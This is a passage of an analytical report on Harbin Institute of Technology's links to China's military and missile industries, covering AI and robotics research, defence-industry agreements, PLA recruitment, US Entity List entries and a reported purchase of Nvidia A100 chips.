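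Zhang is also chief scientist and co-founder of Ruoyu Technology, which the Shenzhen campus incubated and partly owns. Ruoyu develops embodied AI, and its Jiutian model is meant to be the "brain" of a robot. Jiutian is supposed to take in a scene, break a long task into steps and generate the movements for each, whereas a conventional industrial robot repeats programmed movements. Song gives no test results, so the prize and the company's funding are evidence of official and commercial confidence, not of how well the robots perform.

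The Harbin campus has its own robot companies. Xinhua's *Former industrial base in northeast China finds new ambition in robotics* (2026) describes Dexbot, a maker of robotic hands founded in 2024 and based on decades of research at an HIT laboratory. Other recent spin-offs work on medical robots, farm equipment and machines that build ice sculptures, one of which reportedly replaces about 30 skilled workers. HIT's space robots drew on the same skills in gripping and arm control.

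### Research on when language models are wrong

When a language model directs a robot, a false statement from the model can cause a wrong movement. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is HIT's most visible work on this kind of reliability. Hallucination means false or unsupported output that a model presents with confidence. Eight of the survey's 11 authors gave HIT addresses, and the other three gave Huawei addresses.

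Huang and colleagues distinguish factual errors, in which a language model contradicts a known fact or invents one, from faithfulness errors, in which it ignores the user's instruction, misreports a document or contradicts its own reasoning. Checking a fact requires an outside source, but software can test a summary for faithfulness using only the document it summarises. A summary that passes this test can still repeat errors from the document.

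The survey traces the causes to errors and gaps in the training data, training that rewards a fluent answer even when the model lacks the knowledge, and randomness in how the model picks the next word. Letting the model look things up helps with the data problems, but the model can still retrieve the wrong page or misread the right one.

Other researchers continue to build on this work. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, cites the survey. The harder cases now involve agents, which are models that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), which did not come from HIT, finds relatively little research on detecting agents' errors, and least on errors in memory and in communication between agents. Perception errors show up early, but a corrupted memory may not affect the result until many steps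 later, when it is hard to locate. Robots that have to plan long tasks, such as Ruoyu's, would presumably face this problem too.

HIT's Shenzhen campus also has a city-funded laboratory for "large model intelligence and safety", which Zhang directs. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the name could cover anything from preventing false answers to keeping out hackers. In July 2025 the Harbin computing faculty ran a summer school with Skoltech, a Russian technology institute. HIT says trusted AI was one of the school's four subjects.

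### Military links in the open literature

Chen Jianguo, who wrote the 2025 review on space arms with six others, is also affiliated with Aerospace Times Feihong Technology, a Beijing company within CASC that makes military drones. Kadidal and Parakala (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes, describe Feihong's FH-95 as an aircraft for electronic warfare, reconnaissance and strike. It is meant to collect data on enemy ground stations so that combat aircraft can attack deep in hostile territory, and it had reportedly passed a performance test by July 2022.

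Other drones carry the same FH label. Majumdar's *China demonstrates new UAV capabilities* describes a CASC video in which an FH-901 destroys a tank from above. The FH-901 is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The FH-97, a larger combat drone, was first shown in 2021 as a mock-up on CASC's stand at the Zhuhai air show, according to The War Zone. The 2022 show had a model of the FH-97A, a "loyal wingman" meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. Air Recognition pictured it with several munitions, including the FH-901. These displays show what CASC hoped to sell, but they are not evidence that the PLA flies either aircraft.

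The shared author links HIT's autonomy research to a drone maker, and some of the techniques would transfer, since a drone looking for a vehicle also has to combine visible and infrared images on a small computer. Hu and colleagues mention a Chinese satellite that identified the optical features of target ships as a success for infrared cameras in space. But their paper is a survey of published work on robotic arms, supported by a grant from China's civilian science foundation. Chen could be a company engineer studying at HIT or a researcher with a part-time post at Feihong, and neither arrangement would show that the company used anything in the review.

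The strategy paper by Zhao and colleagues explicitly calls for military technology for attack and defence in space. Hong Liu, a co-author, is a vice-president of HIT and director of its robotics laboratory, according to Xinhua, so he can influence what the laboratory does. The paper also calls for more international cooperation and for recruiting leading specialists from abroad, which foreign universities may find hard to reconcile with its military aims.

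Many papers on guidance are useful to the military even if they state no military purpose. A spacecraft approaching a docking port and a missile approaching an aircraft both have to reduce their distance from a moving target to zero, though only the spacecraft must also bring its relative speed close to zero. The mathematics overlaps so much that a paper's title or funder is a poor guide to how the research could be used. ASPI gives the example of a scientist from the PLA's missile force, also affiliated with HIT, whom Norway expelled in 2015. The authorities had concluded that the research, funded by a Norwegian grant for offshore wind energy, could help to develop hypersonic cruise missiles.

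There is less evidence of this kind for the language groups. Zhang's grants come largely from civilian science funds, and one from MIIT was for office software, though classified projects are unlikely to be publicised. In June 2026 an HIT computing professor gave a keynote at a cyberspace security conference organised by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. This is evidence of contact, but it provides very little information about language models. Nothing in the open literature covered here connects an HIT language model or learned robot planner to a particular weapon.

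### What ASPI's research rankings count

ASPI ranks HIT among the world's top ten institutions for "high-impact research" in 23 technologies, including radar, electronic warfare, underwater drones, advanced robotics, the operation of autonomous systems, batteries and biofuels. Language processing, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is not among them, so HIT's best results in these rankings are in engineering.

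"High-impact" here means highly cited. For each technology, ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker searches a database of published papers, keeps the most-cited tenth from each year over a five-year period, and compares how many each institution produced. This is a reasonable way to find out where much of the influential open research comes from, but it is less good at separating uses, since a paper on radar may concern weather, cars or missiles. Surveys can also be highly cited without describing any new device.

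Citation counts almost necessarily leave out secret work, because other researchers cannot cite what they cannot read. If HIT moved its best radar engineers to a classified project, they would publish less and its ranking would probably fall, even as its military contribution grew. Citations also don't show what equipment is in service. Liu Yongtan's experimental radar at Weihai was detecting ships in 1990, but counting later papers would not reveal how many such radars China now has on its coast.

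## What contracts, purchases and export rules show about missile and military work

Secret research does not appear in citation counts, but the partners, recruits and equipment it needs sometimes leave public records. For HIT, these records include agreements with China's missile makers, a PLA recruitment notice, a purchase of American AI chips and a US government finding about missiles. They relate more directly to weapons than HIT's published papers do, although most give little technical detail.

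### Agreements with the missile makers

HIT has run a joint research centre with CASC since November 2008. ASPI reports that the centre receives 10 million yuan a year for aerospace research, about half a percent of what HIT reportedly spent on defence research in 2018. The centre therefore probably matters more as a permanent link between the two organisations than as a source of money. ASPI does not say whether the centre works on CASC's missiles or on its satellites and space rockets.

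The agreement with CASIC is stronger evidence of missile work, because CASIC mainly makes missiles. According to ASPI, the university and CASIC agreed in May 2010 to set up five joint laboratories. Three were to work on rapid-response vehicles, guidance and control, and thermal protection, which are central to missile design. The other two were for equipment manufacturing and automotive electronics.

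A rapid-response vehicle is one that a crew can launch at short notice. Solid-fuel rockets suit this because crews can store them already fuelled. A quick launch gives an enemy less time to find and destroy a missile on the ground, and it helps a government replace a lost satellite quickly. CASIC also makes Kuaizhou, a solid-fuel rocket for launching small satellites.

Guidance works out the path to the target, and control moves the fins or engine nozzle to keep the missile on that path. Both depend on knowing where the missile is. Many missiles estimate this by measuring their own acceleration and adding it up over time, so small errors grow. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant amount a, the error in position after a time t is

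e = ½ × a × t²

An acceleration error of 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of the Earth's gravity, grows into a position error of 180 metres after ten minutes. That is enough for a missile with a conventional warhead to miss most targets, so designers add corrections from satellite navigation, star sightings or a sensor that detects the target.

Thermal protection keeps a fast vehicle from melting. Air piles up in front of the nose and heats as it slows down. At moderate speeds, its temperature is roughly

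T₀ = T × (1 + 0.2 × M²)

where T is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvin and M is the vehicle's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. At five times the speed of sound in air at 220 K (−53 °C), this gives 1,320 K, or about 1,050 °C. Aluminium melts at 660 °C. HIT, which has a defence laboratory for composites in special environments, could apply its knowledge of heat-resistant materials to a missile or to a capsule bringing back lunar soil.

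The other two fields are harder to interpret. Equipment manufacturing could cover almost any kind of equipment, and automotive electronics might be used in the trucks that carry mobile missiles or in ordinary cars.

Given CASIC's business, the list as a whole suggests missile work. But ASPI reports only an agreement to create the five laboratories, and does not confirm that all of them opened or describe what they produced. CASIC and HIT renewed their partnership in January 2022, promising more joint recruitment of researchers and new joint laboratories for "new-concept" technology.

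HIT has signed similar agreements with much of the rest of China's defence industry. In 2023 it agreed with Norinco and China South Industries, two state weapons makers, to cooperate on research and training in advanced ammunition and defence equipment. This is the most explicit reference to weapons in the agreements ASPI lists. A December 2023 framework with China Electronics Corporation covers AI, cybersecurity and digital infrastructure. Such frameworks usually state intentions and leave projects to later contracts, so the mention of AI is weak evidence of actual joint work.

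A 2024 project with the 709 Research Institute, part of the state shipbuilding group, concerns real-time virtualisation, which lets several programs share one computer without any of them missing a deadline. Both warship combat systems and factory controllers need this.

### Direct links with the PLA

In January 2024 HIT and a unit of the PLA's Strategic Support Force opened a "National Defence Talent Training Base" on campus. ASPI describes it as a dedicated recruitment pipeline for the force, which was then responsible for military space, cyber and electronic warfare. China dissolved the force three months later and divided its work among new branches. ASPI does not say which branch, if any, took over the base.

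In February 2025 General Yang Xuejun, president of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, visited HIT to expand joint research and doctoral training. The academy is the PLA's leading research institution, so its president's visit shows serious interest on both sides, but not which subjects they discussed.

HIT's careers site posted the recruitment notice from PLA Unit 63839 in March 2025, and ASPI found the accompanying brochure on Sohu, a Chinese web portal. The unit offered research posts in aerospace and AI, with access to national key laboratories and annual research budgets of more than 1 million yuan per person. The entire annual budget of HIT's joint centre with CASC would cover fewer than ten research budgets of that size. Senior specialists could earn 600,000 to 1 million yuan a year before tax.

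The notice is good evidence that a PLA unit wanted HIT graduates for AI research, but it does not show how many applied or joined. Any who joined would have worked on the unit's research, not HIT's. Training people is probably HIT's largest contribution to the armed forces and the hardest to trace to a particular weapon.

HIT also has ties to civilian intelligence. ASPI reports that the Ministry of State Security funds information-security research there, and that a report for the USCC named HIT as one of four universities focused on research with uses in information warfare.

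### The US finding on missiles

The US Commerce Department put HIT on its Entity List on 5 June 2020. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, gave the reason in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020): HIT "has sought to use U.S. technology for Chinese missile programs." This is the most direct official statement about HIT and missiles. The bureau also found that HIT had acquired or tried to acquire American goods in support of PLA programmes.

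It made the same finding about two Harbin companies, Harbin Chuangyue and Harbin Yun Li Da. One address listed for Yun Li Da is Building 7, 92 West Dazhi Street, and HIT's own entry also lists 92 West Dazhi Street. The rule does not explain the connection, but a company on the university's site would have been a convenient buyer.

The wording about HIT is stronger than for some others on the list. The same rule added several companies, including the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360, because they posed a significant risk of becoming involved in military procurement, while the finding on HIT concerns things it had already done. However, "sought to use" is weaker than "used", and the sentence about HIT does not mention AI.

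The legal standard for listing an organisation is fairly low. Officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has been involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee from the departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add an organisation by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one, so HIT's continued presence on the list does not show that officials have found new evidence.

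The bureau did not publish the facts behind its finding, and the rule does not name a missile, an American product or a date. Governments often withhold such details to protect their sources, but without them outsiders cannot check the claim. It is still believable because HIT had agreed ten years earlier to work with China's main missile maker on guidance and thermal protection. That agreement does not show, however, that any American technology reached a missile.

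### What the listing did to HIT

Anyone sending HIT an item covered by US export rules now needs a licence, and officials refuse applications by default. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List* page, this requirement can cover even ordinary goods that exporters could otherwise send to China without a licence.

Within days, HIT students had lost access to MATLAB, Lew and Xue reported in June 2020 in *US military ban locks two Chinese universities out of popular software*. MATLAB is an American program for numerical calculation that engineers use to analyse data and design control systems. Students at Harbin Engineering University, a separate institution that joined the list on the same day, lost access too.

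An HIT spokesman said the university had just learned of the ban and did not yet know how many students and subjects it would affect. Hua Chunying, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, was not familiar with the case but accused the United States of a "deep-rooted Cold War mentality" and "political oppression of China". In Lew and Xue's account, neither spokesperson addressed the missile finding.

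MATLAB can be used to design a missile's autopilot, but also to model a water-treatment plant or complete second-year coursework. The ban probably disrupted teaching more than it slowed weapons research, since students told reporters they had alternatives, including open-source software.

### The changing entry on the Entity List

HIT's Entity List entry does not have footnote 3, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) reserves for military end users in Russia and Belarus. ASPI mistakenly states that the Commerce Department designated HIT a "footnote 3" military end user in March 2023.

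ASPI may have confused it with footnote 4, which HIT did have for a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave that footnote to 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including HIT, its language-research partner iFlytek and seven national supercomputing centres. Footnote 4 extends the licence requirement to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software. Without the footnote, a Chinese supercomputer builder could buy many American-designed parts from factories outside the United States.

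| Date | Change to HIT's entry | Footnote |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | HIT joins the list, with addresses in Harbin, Weihai and Shenzhen | None |
| October 2022 | Licence rule extends to certain foreign-made goods | 4 |
| March 2023 | Bureau adds nine aliases and nine addresses | None |
| September 2025 | Bureau corrects the aliases | None |

The 2022 rule also refers to computing facilities used to design stealth technology, space planes and hypersonic missiles, but this is not a finding about HIT. The passage directly follows a discussion of seven organisations that joined the list in April 2021, and HIT was not among them. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not specify which of the 28 had such facilities.

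HIT's entry lost footnote 4 in March 2023, in what looks like a drafting error. The rule that removed it listed only new names and addresses as changes to HIT's entry. Northwestern Polytechnical University, another of the Seven Sons, lost its footnote in the same rule, while the chip designer Higon, whose entry the rule did not change, still has one. All nine of HIT's new aliases also began with "Harbin Engineering University", an obvious mistake.

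There is some evidence against this explanation. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) corrected typographical errors in 27 entries, including HIT's and Northwestern Polytechnical's. It put HIT's own name on the nine aliases but did not restore either university's footnote. HIT's current entry in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, has neither footnote 3 nor footnote 4, and exporters must follow that text whatever the reason the footnotes are missing.

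The listing's aliases have included the Weihai and Shenzhen campuses since 2020. The 2023 revision mostly added institutes that HIT runs in other cities, such as those for robots in Wuhu, new materials in Wuxi and environmental protection in Yixing. Like ASPI's risk rating, the listing applies equally to pollution research and missile research.

### Listings in other countries

Several other governments restrict or warn against dealings with HIT. Japan lists it among foreign end users under the category "missiles" and kept it there in a February 2025 update. Taiwan banned academic exchanges with the Seven Sons in March 2025. Canada included HIT in the January 2024 version of its Named Research Organizations list, which covers institutions it considers the highest risk to national security.

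Japan's listing is the most relevant because it is based on the same concern as the American one. But allied governments share intelligence and read each other's lists, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate investigations would be. ASPI's summaries of the three listings do not describe any evidence behind them.

### Eight Nvidia chips

A procurement notice is the clearest record of HIT buying restricted AI hardware. Baptista reported for Reuters in March 2026 that HIT had bought a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips from the American company Super Micro. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* dates the purchase to July 2025. Baptista could not establish how the server was sourced, and HIT did not respond to questions.

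The United States has restricted A100 exports to China since 2022. CRN's *Supermicro Servers With Nvidia GPUs Sold To China Military-Linked Universities* points out that the servers may have entered China legally before then, since Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020. But HIT was added to the Entity List in June 2020, and the list also covers transfers within China. If US export rules covered the server, a Chinese dealer who had imported it legally would still have needed an American licence to transfer it to HIT.

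Such purchases are not unusual. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by the Washington research group C4ADS, counted at least 56 restricted American-designed chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. Regional resellers handled many of the deals, and buyers often included the chips in large orders for other goods. C4ADS does not name HIT, but its findings show how a server could reach a listed university without a direct sale from the United States.

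The server's computing power is easier to work out. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second at the reduced precision common in AI training. Assume that training keeps the chips busy 40% of the time. In a 30-day month, or 2.59 million seconds, eight chips perform

8 × 312 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹ operations

Training a language model takes about six operations for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and each word or word piece in the training text. For a model with 7 billion parameters, a month's work covers

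2.6 × 10²¹ ÷ (6 × 7 × 10⁹) ≈ 62 billion words or word pieces

This is enough to train a small model, though developers generally train models of that size on much more text. It is far below the scale of a frontier model. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. HIT's server would need about 320 years to perform that many.

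The server is also much less powerful than the supercomputers that worried American officials in 2022. Their rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can reach at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations a second) in double precision, the more exact arithmetic that airflow simulations often need, or 200 petaflops in single precision. Eight A100s can reach about 0.16 petaflops in double precision.

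Much military AI does not need anything so large. On the same assumptions, the server could adapt an existing 7-billion-parameter model with 100 million words of specialist text in little more than an hour. It could also train a network to recognise ships in satellite images or to steer a robotic arm. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Baptista that faster Chinese research could help with weapons design, military planning and autonomous weapons. That concern is reasonable for chip sales in general, but the reported details of HIT's purchase do not include the server's purpose, and a university with thousands of computing students has many ordinary uses for eight chips.

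### Espionage and misconduct cases

In the oldest case that ASPI cites, the Boeing engineer Dongfan "Greg" Chung mailed company manuals on flight stress to a professor at HIT in 1979. A US court later convicted him of economic espionage. The case shows that HIT received protected American aerospace knowledge, but this happened more than 40 years before the Entity List finding.

In 2017 the Wall Street Journal found North Korean doctoral students at HIT, in apparent violation of 2016 UN sanctions. One of them, Kim Kyong Sol, had co-authored research on mechatronics (combined mechanical and electronic engineering) that ASPI says has military applications. The concern is that knowledge could pass from HIT to North Korean weapons makers.

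The case of Hu Xiaoxiang, the PLA missile-force scientist whom Norway expelled in 2015, is the most directly related to missiles and the most contested. According to ASPI, Hu claimed to come from the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology, a cover name for the PLA Rocket Force Engineering University. If so, Hu concealed a military employer from the Norwegian hosts, which is serious whatever the research was about.

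Hu challenged the expulsion in the Norwegian courts. ASPI reports the authorities' conclusion about hypersonic missiles but not the litigation. The authorities were judging what someone might do with the knowledge, and did not find that it had been used in a missile. The case is also stronger evidence about the PLA than about HIT, which ASPI mentions only as an additional affiliation.
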